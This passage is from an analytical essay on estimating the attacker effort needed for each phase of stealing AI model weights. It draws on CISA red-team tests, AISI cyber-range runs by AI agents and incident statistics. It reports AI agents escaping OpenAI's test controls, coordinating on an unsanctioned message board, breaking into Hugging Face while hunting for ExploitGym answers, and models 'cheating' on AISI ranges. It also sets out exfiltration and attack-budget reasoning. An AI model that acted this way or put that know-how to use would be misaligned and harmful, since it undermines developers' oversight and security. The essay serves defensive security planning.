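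However, the exercise may have spared the team a larger setback. The defenders noticed unusual use of a powerful key on a management server that led to six sensitive systems. According to CISA, the organisation would have had to shut that server down in a real attack, which would have significantly affected its business. An AI developer might similarly hesitate to remove an intruder if that meant stopping a training run.

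The team never found a path to the network that held the industrial devices, although the trusted agents had supplied its address range. It also kept access to administrators' workstations for several weeks, hoping that someone would connect one to another network, but as far as it knew nobody did. A few more days might have shown whether the plan cut short in 2022 worked, but extra time would not have helped with these failures if no path existed. The log for an unfinished phase should therefore record what the team still lacked, such as time or a path.

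### The same attack on two organisations

In August 2026, CISA published a comparison of two tests it had run at the same time. The targets were a water utility and a government services organisation, and the methods were nearly identical, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that the utility's staff took the affected machines off the network after 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the government organisation, the team gained four workstations by phishing from an internal address, and nobody responded. Martin Riley of the security firm Bridewell, quoted in IT Pro's *The perfect SOC*, also says the utility took up to 20 minutes to contain the threat.

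CISA reported that its red team gained full control of the Windows domain at both organisations (Paganini, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, 2026). But the utility had stopped the initial intrusion, and the test there continued as an assumed breach (eWeek, *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). The phases form one continuous route from outside only at the government organisation, so the same final result represents a different amount of attacker effort in each case.

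The utility also exposes a weakness in defining entry as control of one machine. By that definition the team finished the phase, even though it lost the machines within minutes. Suppose an attacker needs 30 minutes on average to turn a phished machine into a more lasting position, with an equal chance of success at every moment. Three machines that last 10, 2 and 20 minutes give it 32 minutes in all, and a chance of

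1 − e^(−32/30) = 66%

of succeeding on at least one. If it needs four hours on average, the chance is only 12%. A red team should therefore record how long each foothold lasted as well as what it cost to get.

### Alerts and what came of them

Alarms went off at most of these organisations, but often nobody acted on them. IT Pro reports that staff at the government organisation in 2026 closed one alert as a false positive because they could not work out who owned the server. During SILENTSHIELD, security software quarantined several of the red team's tools, including the first phishing program, but staff did not always review such alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating odd traffic on the Solaris side without the security team knowing. The red team noticed the investigation and reinstalled its software elsewhere.

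CISA nevertheless describes the SILENTSHIELD team as undetected throughout the covert part. In a similarly broad summary of the 2022 test, it writes that the organisation missed the team's activity even when the team tried to provoke a response. The detailed results, however, list three reactions to the 13 provoked events. The defenders stopped one attempt to collect data and isolated the machine, antivirus software removed a malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack.

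A cost estimate needs more detail than whether an attack was detected. An alert that nobody reads has no effect on the attackers. An investigation that makes them reinstall their software might delay them by a few hours, while isolation after two minutes can remove their foothold. The control team could log what each alert led to and what access the attackers lost, as well as the times of detection and containment.

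Success in one phase can also reduce the work needed in later phases. Some SILENTSHIELD defenders discussed their investigations using accounts in the domain that the red team controlled. According to IntelFusions, in 2026 the team read the government organisation's security email to check whether anyone had noticed it. An attacker who can read such messages knows when to pause and when to continue. A separate team that starts on a weight server without access to the defenders' messages may have to work more cautiously, and so take more hours than a thief who had already taken over the company's email would need.

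### Data leaving the network

The tests provide a little evidence about moving data out of a network. In 2022, the team sent 1 GB of mock sensitive data to an outside system, and nobody reacted. During SILENTSHIELD, a bug in one of the team's programs caused 8 GB of traffic in one afternoon, and the organisation's tools did not flag it. In the test published in November 2024, a control on web traffic probably blocked the first attempt to send 1 GB, but the team succeeded when it split the data into smaller pieces. Hours later, the organisation blocked the destination and cut off the machine.

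These amounts are small compared with a frontier model. At 8 GB an afternoon, 1 TB would take 125 afternoons, and the 62.5 GB that could be enough under RAND's assumptions would take about eight. The team was not trying to send data quickly, so a thief might be faster.

The 2024 result suggests measuring how much data leaves before defenders react. If a thief can send 1 GB an hour from a compromised machine but always loses the machine after five hours, stealing 62.5 GB takes 13 rounds. Between rounds, the thief has to find another machine and another destination for the data. If each replacement takes ten hours of skilled work, the 12 replacements add 120 hours to the transfer. A test that ended after the first gigabyte would not measure any of that added work.

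## Trials on simulated networks with human attackers and AI agents

CISA could not repeat its tests under the same conditions, because by the end of each one the red team knew the network and the defenders had sometimes cut off machines or installed a missing patch. The operators of a cyber range, a simulated network for running and measuring attacks safely, can restore a saved copy of the network after every attempt. This lets them time many attackers on the same phase, all starting from the same state.

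Repeated runs can be used to estimate the mean cost of a phase, but this may take many runs. In the earlier lognormal example, the standard deviation of a phase's cost is 1.31 times the mean, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 41% of the mean. Reducing that to 10% takes about 172 runs.

*An Experimental Approach for Estimating Cyber Risk* (Di Tizio, Massacci and colleagues, 2020) proposes using cyber ranges to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. Records of real attacks are a weaker basis for this because they may mostly describe unskilled attackers who got caught, whereas researchers can see everything attackers try on a range. The two proposed measures are the share of teams that succeed in the time allowed and the inverse of the time a team takes. The second is a rate, not a probability, since a team that takes half an hour scores 2 per hour. The rate is more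 useful for costing a phase, because its inverse is the mean effort in the model that Ortalo and colleagues used.

Di Tizio and colleagues also discuss whether students or professionals can stand in for criminals. One difference is motivation, since people in a hacking competition keep attacking until time runs out, while many real attackers soon move on to an easier target. This matters less for weight theft, because a state that wants one particular model cannot switch to an easier target.

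### Human attackers on identical networks

Attempts to measure attackers' effort go back to the 1990s. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 1998 a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, worked on profiling cyber terrorists and quantifying the effect of defences. The programme assumed an intelligent, well-funded attacker who had specific targets and avoided risk. In 2000, Schudel and Wood hypothesised that researchers can measure "adversary work factor" and that it reveals the relative strengths and weaknesses of complex information systems.

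Bellevue University compares the idea to Underwriters Laboratories' ratings for safes, which are based partly on how long a safe must withstand a burglary attempt. Rating a network the same way requires first defining the attacker's skill, tools, starting point and goal. Bodeau and Graubart later found that Red Team Work Factor was too vague for good comparisons, which suggests that experimenters did not always define these conditions.

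*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade et al., 2019) controlled these conditions much more tightly and was, to the researchers' knowledge, the largest study of its kind on professional red teamers. More than 130 people took part over two days. Each worked alone on an identical copy of a simulated company network with 50 machines and 130 user accounts, and was told in the instructions that they already had a foothold. Some copies also contained 50 decoys, which answered network scans almost exactly as real machines would but could not be broken into. The researchers warned some participants, including some who faced no decoys, that there might be deception on the network.

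The 2021 analysis covers a full day of attacks. Of 139 participants, it excludes five because of data collection problems, one who did not meet the selection criteria, and ten whose session started late and left them less time. The other 123 were in four groups of 28 to 35. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues measured the participants' progress using their keystrokes, network traffic and notes. The group that had both decoys and a warning showed the greatest change in behaviour compared with the group that had neither.

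Ferguson-Walter (2022), in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, concludes from a series of experiments that decoys slow down and confuse experienced red teamers. In *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), participants who believed they were being deceived were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt. The effort a phase takes can therefore depend on what attackers believe about the defences, so a staged exercise should record what the control team told the red team.

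The study does not provide a phase cost because participants had a fixed time to learn as much as they could about the network, with no end state to reach. A trial meant for costing would set an end state and measure the time taken to reach it. The second day's results also don't show how much practice helps. Every group's conditions changed overnight, so any improvement could have come from experience or from the new conditions.

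A more recent RAND trial did use tasks with a clear end. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI agents the same capture-the-flag tasks, in which the attacker exploits a weakness to find a hidden "flag". The people included novices and technical users, some with a background in security. They had eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025, but almost never solved the harder tasks. AI agents using models available in April 2026 solved every task in under an hour, with total model charges of less than $20.

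Most of the people would have needed more than eight hours to finish a hard task, but how much more is unknown. A few months later, an agent could do one for at most a few dollars and a little human supervision. A phase cost measured in 2025 could therefore be badly out of date by 2026, even if the target had not changed. The estimate of the skill required can change too, because a thief no longer needs to find a specialist for a part of the theft that an agent can do.

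### AI agents on "The Last Ones"

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four separate parts. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

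The agent starts with access to the network, so every run is an assumed breach. The range mainly tests movement, one of the four phases of weight theft.

AISI limits each run to 100 million tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies charge for the tokens that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first completions, by an Anthropic model, in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a newer version of that model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports the result. Moonshot AI has since released the model's weights for anyone to download.

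| Model | Date of report | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |

Kimi K3 still performed significantly worse than the most capable recent models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before.

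Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. Three successes in ten, for example, are consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and completed the range nine times between them, the newer one would have six or more of those completions about 18% of the time. The newer version's lead could therefore be partly luck, although AISI also found it stronger on other tests.

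The average number of steps gives some idea of where the runs failed. The first version averaged 22 steps over its ten attempts. Since three of them reached all 32, the other seven averaged about 18. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 never finished, but it averaged 16 steps, half of the total. A company that looked only at complete attacks would miss that progress.

### From tokens to the cost of a phase

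An agent's log shows how many tokens it had used when it reached each milestone. Subtracting the figure for the previous milestone gives the tokens it spent on that part of the attack. To count failures too, an analyst can use the same method as for human teams that ran out of time:

cost of a phase = price per token × tokens spent on it by all runs / number of runs that finished it.

AISI's posts do not give token figures for each milestone, so the token counts in this example are invented. Ten runs each use 20 million tokens to finish the first half of an attack. In the second half, four runs finish after another 40 million tokens each, and six use their remaining 80 million without finishing. The price comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which puts a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85 at July 2026 list prices, or $0.85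 per million tokens.

| Method | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four complete attacks | 60 million | $51 |
| Sum of the two phase costs, counting failures | 180 million | $153 |
| All tokens divided by complete attacks | 210 million | $178.50 |

The first method leaves out the failed runs. The second corresponds to the earlier case of retrying a failed phase, and the third to the case of starting again. Every run on AISI's range starts from the beginning, so the last row gives the actual cost per complete attack.

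The cost of attempting the whole range can be estimated in dollars. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* puts the per-token price of Mythos Preview at five times that of Opus 4.6. If Mythos Preview uses the same mix of tokens, a full run costs 5 × $85 = $425, and ten runs cost $4,250. That works out to $1,417 per success for the first version, which succeeded three times, and $708 for the newer version, which succeeded six times.

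These figures assume that successful runs used their full budget. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* states only that no model completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. If every successful run had finished at 30 million tokens, the cost per success would fall to $1,119 for the first version and $411 for the newer one.

Bowley estimates a much higher cost for the first version, $2,900 to $3,500 per success, and concludes that a human expert would be cheaper. He puts each run at about $880, which at his own prices would buy about 220 million tokens. That is more than twice AISI's limit, so his figure is probably too high. He also counts 14 hours of human work instead of AISI's 20. At his rate of $125 to $190 an hour, 20 hours would cost $2,500 to $3,800.

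At these prices, the newer version is probably cheaper than the expert. Its true success rate could be as low as 26%, but even then a success would cost about $1,600. The first version's success rate is uncertain enough that a success could cost anywhere from about $650 to $6,400, so it could be cheaper or more expensive than the expert. The token price leaves out the cost of the people who set up and supervise the agent, and the human figure assumes that an expert would succeed every time.

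The token limit on each run also affects the cost. If a run may use B tokens and succeeds with probability p(B), a success takes at most B / p(B) tokens on average. Suppose the success rates are 5% at 30 million tokens, 30% at 100 million and 45% at 200 million, where only the 30% is a measured result. The expected totals are 600 million, 333 million and 444 million tokens, so the 100 million limit would need the fewest. AISI found that performance was still rising at 100 million, so the best limit in practice could be higher. A thief would choose the limit that needed the fewest tokens per success, and a test that used a different one would overstate the thief's cost.

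Prices also differ greatly between models. A full run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, costs $1.19 at the developer's list price. On individual tasks that both models solved every time, it cost $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. But on "The Last Ones" it made less progress than an Anthropic model released seven months earlier. An Opus run costs as much as 71 DeepSeek runs, but the lower price is no advantage if none of those runs finishes. A cost per token is therefore useful only alongside the same model's success rate on the same phase.

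### Adding up short phases

AISI also looked at how the tokens that an agent needs grow with the length of the task. For 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, it compared the time a skilled human would take with the fewest tokens that any agent had used to succeed. The relationship is roughly a power law:

tokens = k × tᵃ,

where t is the human time, k is a constant and the exponent a is about 0.7 to 1.0. If a is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long takes twice as many tokens. If a is 0.7, it takes only about 1.6 times as many, and measuring an attack in short pieces makes the total too high.

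Suppose a 20-hour attack needs 30 million tokens, and a company tests it as four separate phases of five human hours each. The third row is included because the rounded examples AISI gives with this result suggest a higher exponent.

| Exponent | Tokens for each phase | Sum of four phases | Error in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11.4 million | 45.5 million | 52% too high |
| 1.0 | 7.5 million | 30 million | None |
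| 1.7 | 2.8 million | 11.4 million | 62% too low |

In those examples, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. If token use rises a thousandfold when the time rises 60-fold, the exponent is log 1000 / log 60, or about 1.7. The examples may be too rough for this estimate, since "thousands" could mean several hundred thousand, which would fit an exponent near 1. The fitted range is better evidence, but it comes from comparing different tasks, and the phases of one attack may not follow the same curve.

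Adding up the costs of separately tested phases can overstate the cost of a full attack, because an agent that starts in the middle has to explore the network again. It can also understate the cost, because each action in a long attack can cost more when the agent has more to reread. Suppose each action adds 2,000 tokens to the agent's record, and the agent reads the whole record before the next action. The agent then reads 7.3 million tokens over two separate runs of 60 actions, but 14.5 million over one run of 120.

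Summarising the record largely removes this effect. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), models replaced earlier work with a summary once the record passed 130,000 tokens. In the example this would happen after about 65 actions, so the second half of the long run would cost little more than it would from a fresh start. But a summary may leave out a detail the agent needs later. A company that measures phases with one agent setup and the whole attack with another could therefore mistake a difference in memory for a difference in the defences.

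Separate tests also need a high token limit. AISI estimated the length of cyber task that a model could complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when the limit went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. If an agent fails to finish a phase within the lower limit, the test gives only a lower bound on that phase's cost.

### What the simulated networks leave out

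The 20-hour figure for "The Last Ones" is an estimate. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its shorter tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. The figure affects any comparison with human labour or a red team's hours, but not the token cost of an attack.

The lack of defenders matters more for costing a theft. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders or defensive tools, and an agent loses nothing by setting off an alert. According to Bowley, the best Opus 4.6 run took about ten hours. At the water utility that CISA tested in 2026, staff removed the compromised machines within 20 minutes. An agent at that speed would have lost its foothold early in the attack, unless it had first spread to machines that the defenders missed. AISI plans ranges with monitoring and real-time response, which would provide better evidence about the cost of avoiding detection.

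The builders of a range also plant its weaknesses and arrange them in a chain, so a path to the goal always exists. CISA's red team had no such guarantee, and in one test it never found a way to the industrial devices. Trials on a range therefore measure the cost of following an existing path, and an estimate for a real company also has to include the probability that such a path exists.

Attackers on a range can also find paths that its builders didn't intend. AISI found that every model it checked for such behaviour sometimes took actions outside the rules of the test, which AISI calls cheating. This happened in between 7.8% of runs (Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A thief could use a shortcut that existed in the real network, but not one that existed only because of how the test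 was built. If one of the first version's three successes had depended on a shortcut of the second kind, the cost per genuine success would rise from $1,417 to $2,125.

None of these ranges contains a checkpoint store. The attack on "The Last Ones" ends with control of the network, so it doesn't test obtaining decryption keys, getting past an approval that requires several people, or copying terabytes over a limited connection. Adding the cost of moving through this range to the cost of accessing a real developer's checkpoint store would combine figures from two different networks.

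A developer could instead test a staging copy, a separate version of its own systems that it uses for trying out changes. AISI staff spent two weeks using AI models to look for mistakes in a staging version of their research platform. They found several problems that nobody had planted, including one that let attackers impersonate other users. A developer could put a harmless file in a staging copy of its checkpoint store and restore the copy after each attempt. This would allow repeated trials, as a range does, on the developer's own configuration, but without real employees and their habits.

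### Granted and earned starting points

Ranges also make it possible to test directly whether phase costs add up. One group of attackers starts at the beginning. A second group of equal skill starts from a midpoint that the organisers saved during an earlier attack, and the organisers compare

mean cost of the whole attack

with

mean cost of the first half + mean cost of the second half from the saved midpoint.

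If the two are equal, a company can measure the cost of each half separately and add them. The first group's logs already give the cost of the first half, so the test is whether the second half costs the same for both groups.

The two groups must still be comparable at the midpoint. Suppose half the teams are strong and need five hours to get from the midpoint to the end, while the other half are weak and need 15. If all the strong teams but only a third of the weak ones reach the midpoint, those that reach it will average 7.5 hours from there. A group placed at the midpoint with equal numbers of strong and weak teams will average ten. The 2.5-hour difference comes from weak teams dropping out rather than from the starting point. Choosing a midpoint that nearly every team reaches avoids most of this error. On "The Last Ones", step 11 might be suitable for Opus 4.6, because Bowley reports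 that even its worst run got that far.

AI agents allow a more detailed version of the test. The organisers can copy an agent's record of its work as well as the state of the network, but they can't make a human team forget what it has learned. They could start the second half in several ways:

| Starting point for the second half | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Saved network and the earlier agent's record | Uninterrupted attack | Effect of the interruption itself, which should be small |
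| Saved network, no record | Saved network with the record | Value of what the attacker had learned |
| Clean network and an account issued by the organisers | Saved network, no record | Value of stolen access and installed tools, less the cost of any alarms |

The last row compares a granted start with an earned one. On a range without defenders, alarms would not set attackers back, so an earned foothold would look better than it should. The organisers should also save midpoints from several attacks, because a single team might have been as lucky as the SILENTSHIELD team was with its password file.

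The same experiment could show why agents get stuck. AISI notes that progress charts do not show whether a stalled agent can't carry out the next step or can't keep a long plan going. GLM-5.2, another model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If fresh copies of GLM-5.2 started at step 11 and got past the point where it stalled, the length of the attack would be the more likely cause. Testing each phase separately would then make the whole attack look easier for that model than it is.

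The number of attackers needed is manageable. Suppose the second half takes ten hours on average with a standard deviation of seven, and the researchers want to detect a difference of four hours. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

2 × 7² × 2.8² / 4² = 48 teams.

A single comparison would need 96 professional teams, while the whole Tularosa study had 139 people. With AI agents, 96 full runs would cost about $8,200 at Opus 4.6 prices. AISI has already done 122 runs with seven models to compare two ranges, and it made the exercise public because of what the agents did during it.

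None of the trials described here compared starting points in this way. Every Tularosa participant was told that they had a foothold, and every run on "The Last Ones" starts with network access. The closest result came from RAND's tests, where one AI agent saved time and money by using progress that another agent had already made on the same target. The tests had no matched group without that help, so the result doesn't show how much of the saving came from the head start. It does show why a range has to be restored after every run, because the second agent's cost left out work that the first agent had already done.

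## Phase times and access prices in real intrusions

On a range, attackers can count on a path existing and on nobody throwing them out. Real intruders can't, so their speed is a useful check on the figures from exercises. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm, investigates break-ins for clients, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of this work in 2025. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software and looks for intruders in the data it collects from customers' systems, has published figures for the same year. All of these times start at the attacker's first access:

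| Measure | Ends when | Figure for 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-off time | A second criminal group has access | Median of 22 seconds | Mandiant |
| Breakout time | The attacker moves to another system | Average of 29 minutes, for criminals after money | CrowdStrike |
| Dwell time, all cases | Somebody discovers the intrusion | Median of 14 days | Mandiant |
| Dwell time, espionage | Somebody discovers the intrusion | Median of 122 days | Mandiant |

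None of these figures measures entry, because the clock starts when entry ends. They have the same gap as an assumed-breach exercise.

### Minutes to the first move

CrowdStrike describes the 29-minute average as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds.

These times cover only the first step of movement, and the checkpoint store may be many steps further on. CISA's red team once took two weeks to reach a domain controller, but it could still have made its first move in the first half hour.

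CyberScoop notes that the average covers financially motivated attackers, so it also leaves out state espionage groups, the attackers who matter most for weight theft. It can include very few criminals who wait on the first machine, because if one intruder in a thousand stayed there for three weeks, that would add 30 minutes to the average.

Some thefts involve no breakout. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, without moving between machines. Monitoring software also misses some movement. SANS, a security training organisation, recounts cases from CrowdStrike in which intruders touched only one monitored machine in three hours and did the rest of their work on unmonitored systems.

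Data theft can also start quickly. In one intrusion, it began within four minutes of entry, according to CrowdStrike (2026). Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* gives 72 minutes from entry to data theft in the fastest attacks. The four-minute figure marks only the start of copying, when almost none of a terabyte would have been transferred.

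The 22-second hand-off is the median time between one criminal group breaking into a network and a second group having access to it, down from more than eight hours in 2022. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* explains that the process is often automatic, with the first group installing the second group's software during the break-in. The second group may not use its access straight away, so the hand-off time does not measure the speed of an attack. In a case described in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, about 70 minutes passed before anyone in the second group started working on the network by hand.

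In 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, one group gained access and handed it off to another. The second group starts with a foothold, much like a red team that has been granted access, so an assumed-breach exercise is a fairly realistic model of its part of the attack.

### Days to discovery

Dwell time shows how long intruders can work before somebody discovers them. Discovery may come long after the theft or before the intruder has taken anything, so dwell time is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the time a theft takes.

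The 14-day median includes many attackers who wanted the victim to notice. In 14% of Mandiant's cases, and 44% of its ransomware cases, the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attacker. The 122-day median for espionage is a better guide, because a spy who has copied a model's weights has no reason to announce it. That median also applies to North Korean IT workers, insiders who got their jobs under false identities.

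The overall median time to discovery rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, while the espionage share of the attacker groups that Mandiant observed doubled from 8% to 16%. Mandiant attributes the longer times largely to espionage and the North Korean workers, so the rise may reflect a change in the mix of attackers rather than companies becoming slower at finding ordinary criminals. Companies that found the intruder themselves took a median of about nine days, according to Help Net Security, while those that heard from an outside organisation took 25.

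The biggest omission is intruders whom nobody ever found. Suppose investigators know of seven intrusions, which lasted 2, 5, 9, 14, 30, 122 and 393 days. The median is 14 days. If there were two more that nobody ever discovered, the true median would be 30 days, and with four more it would be 122. With eight more, over half of all intrusions would be undiscovered and there would be no median. Investigators would see the same seven cases each time, so they couldn't tell from those cases how many they had missed.

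Investigators may also be unable to tell when a long intrusion began. Mandiant found that intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program, lasted 393 days on average, but many companies keep logs for only 90 days. In a 393-day case, their logs would be missing the first 303 days. Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that such companies cannot see how the intruder got in.

Despite these gaps, the espionage figure supports the case for granting red teams access. At least half of the espionage intrusions that Mandiant investigated lasted 122 days or more, not counting any preparation before entry. A TIBER-EU red team may have only 84 days for three scenarios.

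### What criminals charge for entry

The closest thing to a public price for the entry phase comes from initial access brokers, criminals who break into company networks and sell the access. Rapid7 found that their average asking price on three forums in the second half of 2024 was just over $2,700, and that 39% of sales were in the $500 to $1,000 range, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*. In its next study, which covered five forums over six months, Rapid7 found an average asking price of $113,275.

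The 40-fold rise in the average price reflects which listings were counted, not a matching rise in the price of access. Two forums that were new to the study supplied 429 of its 530 sale threads. DarkOwl's *What Is Your Data Worth?* reports that a few very large listings pull the average up, and that typical access still sells for between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. As a rough calculation, if 519 of the 530 listings averaged $2,700, the other 11 would need to average about $5.3 million to produce the published average.

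Adding this mean to the costs of other phases would be misleading, even though means are normally the right figures to add. It averages asking prices for different companies, and buyers may never pay the highest ones. SOCRadar's *Dark Web Price Index 2026* (2026) gives a range from the low thousands of dollars into six figures, which is more useful than either average.

The victims whose access is for sale appear to be large, with an average claimed revenue of $3.24 billion. Rapid7 warns that brokers take these numbers from their own online research and may get them wrong. A few huge companies could also raise the average. The access is often ordinary. Remote desktop logins, which let someone operate a computer from elsewhere, made up 21% of listings, and company VPN logins made up another 13% (Rapid7, 2026).

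These prices are for access to whichever companies the brokers managed to enter. Suppose a broker tries a $10 attack on each of 10,000 companies and gets into 50, at an average cost of $2,000 each. If every attempt at every company had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, getting into one chosen company would also take 200 attempts and cost $2,000 on average. But the 50 companies probably shared a weakness, such as an account protected only by a password. Rapid7 found that valid accounts without multifactor authentication were behind 44% of incidents in 2025. If an AI developer has fixed that weakness, another 200 attempts of the same kind won't help.

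The price of access may also depend more on what the buyer plans to do with it than on the work the seller did to get it. Brokers use the victim's revenue to justify their asking prices, and a company with more revenue can pay a larger ransom. A broker who learned that a state wanted access to a particular AI developer could charge far more than the break-in cost.

Forum prices also exclude access that criminals pass directly to partners, as in the hand-offs Mandiant reported. An analyst could reasonably use a few thousand dollars as the price of access for an attacker who will accept any poorly protected company. For an attacker targeting a particular AI developer, that figure is useful only if access to the developer, or to a supplier connected to it, is for sale.

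### Linwei Ding at Google

In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts each of economic espionage and trade secret theft. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* states that he stole thousands of pages of confidential information about AI technology for the benefit of China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the documents concerned AI chip technology and that he wanted to build a start-up in China. He did not take a frontier model's weights.

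According to the 2024 indictment, the copying ran from May 2022 to May 2023, and Google uncovered it in late December 2023 after learning from outside the company that Ding had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. That was about 19 months after the copying began and more than seven months after it ended.

Ding could skip most of the phases. Google had hired him in 2019, so he did not have to break in, and his job let him read the files. A senior Justice Department official said that Ding "abused his privileged access" (Washington Times, 2026). Only the transfer out phase took work that an employee would not normally do.

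Even in that phase, the amount of data was small. SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026) puts it at more than 2,000 pages, or about eight per working day if spread over a year. Assuming 100 KB per page, 2,000 pages would total 200 MB, one five-thousandth of a 1 TB model. Under RAND's example quota of 1 GB a month, an approved researcher could take that much out in the first month. The case is therefore good evidence that an insider can steal valuable documents with little labour, but we can't infer much from it about how hard it is to copy weights.

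The main downside for Ding was the risk of prison, which is part of what Sandia calls intensity. Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) gives maximum sentences of 10 years for each theft count and 15 for each espionage count. A state that recruits an insider also has to find someone willing to accept that risk, and the case doesn't show how much that would cost.

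### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests were internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

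In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a test called ExploitGym. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test was scored. They were not trying to steal frontier model weights.

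The attack on Hugging Face took place from July 11 to 13. METR found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. CyberScoop, citing OpenAI's technical report, reported that the behaviour behind the break-in had emerged more than two months before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes missed signs that models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

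Most of the calendar time therefore came before the agents entered Hugging Face. Timing the attack from entry would give about three days and miss the weeks in which agents learned to get out and communicate. Counting all of those weeks would overstate the time spent on this attack, because the agents were also doing their assigned tasks and accessing other outside systems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to examine only July 7 to 13. A phase cost based on that week alone would leave out most of the preparation.

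The starting point also depends on whose network is under attack. The agents were outsiders to Hugging Face, but they began on OpenAI's own computers, using computing power it supplied, as in an assumed-breach exercise. The starting point at OpenAI is more relevant to weight theft, because a developer's checkpoints are likely to be on its research infrastructure. An outside thief would first have had to gain access to that infrastructure, or get an equally capable model to use against it.

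Seven hundred agents working for three days would be at most 2,100 agent-days, but an agent-day is not a standard amount of labour. If each agent used as many tokens as a full run on AISI's range, which costs an estimated $425 with Mythos Preview, the attack would have cost about $300,000, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. The 700 agents can't be treated as 700 independent attempts, because one agent's discovery could help all the others.

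Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, no more than five days after the attack began. OpenAI took longer to realise that it was involved, so the dwell time was days at Hugging Face but weeks at OpenAI. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI's agents had used, it learned that they had already been revoked.

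This incident could provide better estimates of the cost of each phase than most, because OpenAI controls the systems the attackers ran on. After a criminal break-in, investigators usually have only the victim's logs. If its records are complete enough, OpenAI could count the tokens that agents used in each phase, including on failed attempts, and publish the totals without revealing any methods.

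### Using incident figures in an estimate

Dwell times can replace some of the invented numbers in a cost estimate. The earlier example of a slow transfer assumed that defenders had a 10% chance of noticing the thief each month. If the chance is the same every month, a median of 122 days, or four months, implies

1 − 0.5^(1/4) = 16% a month.

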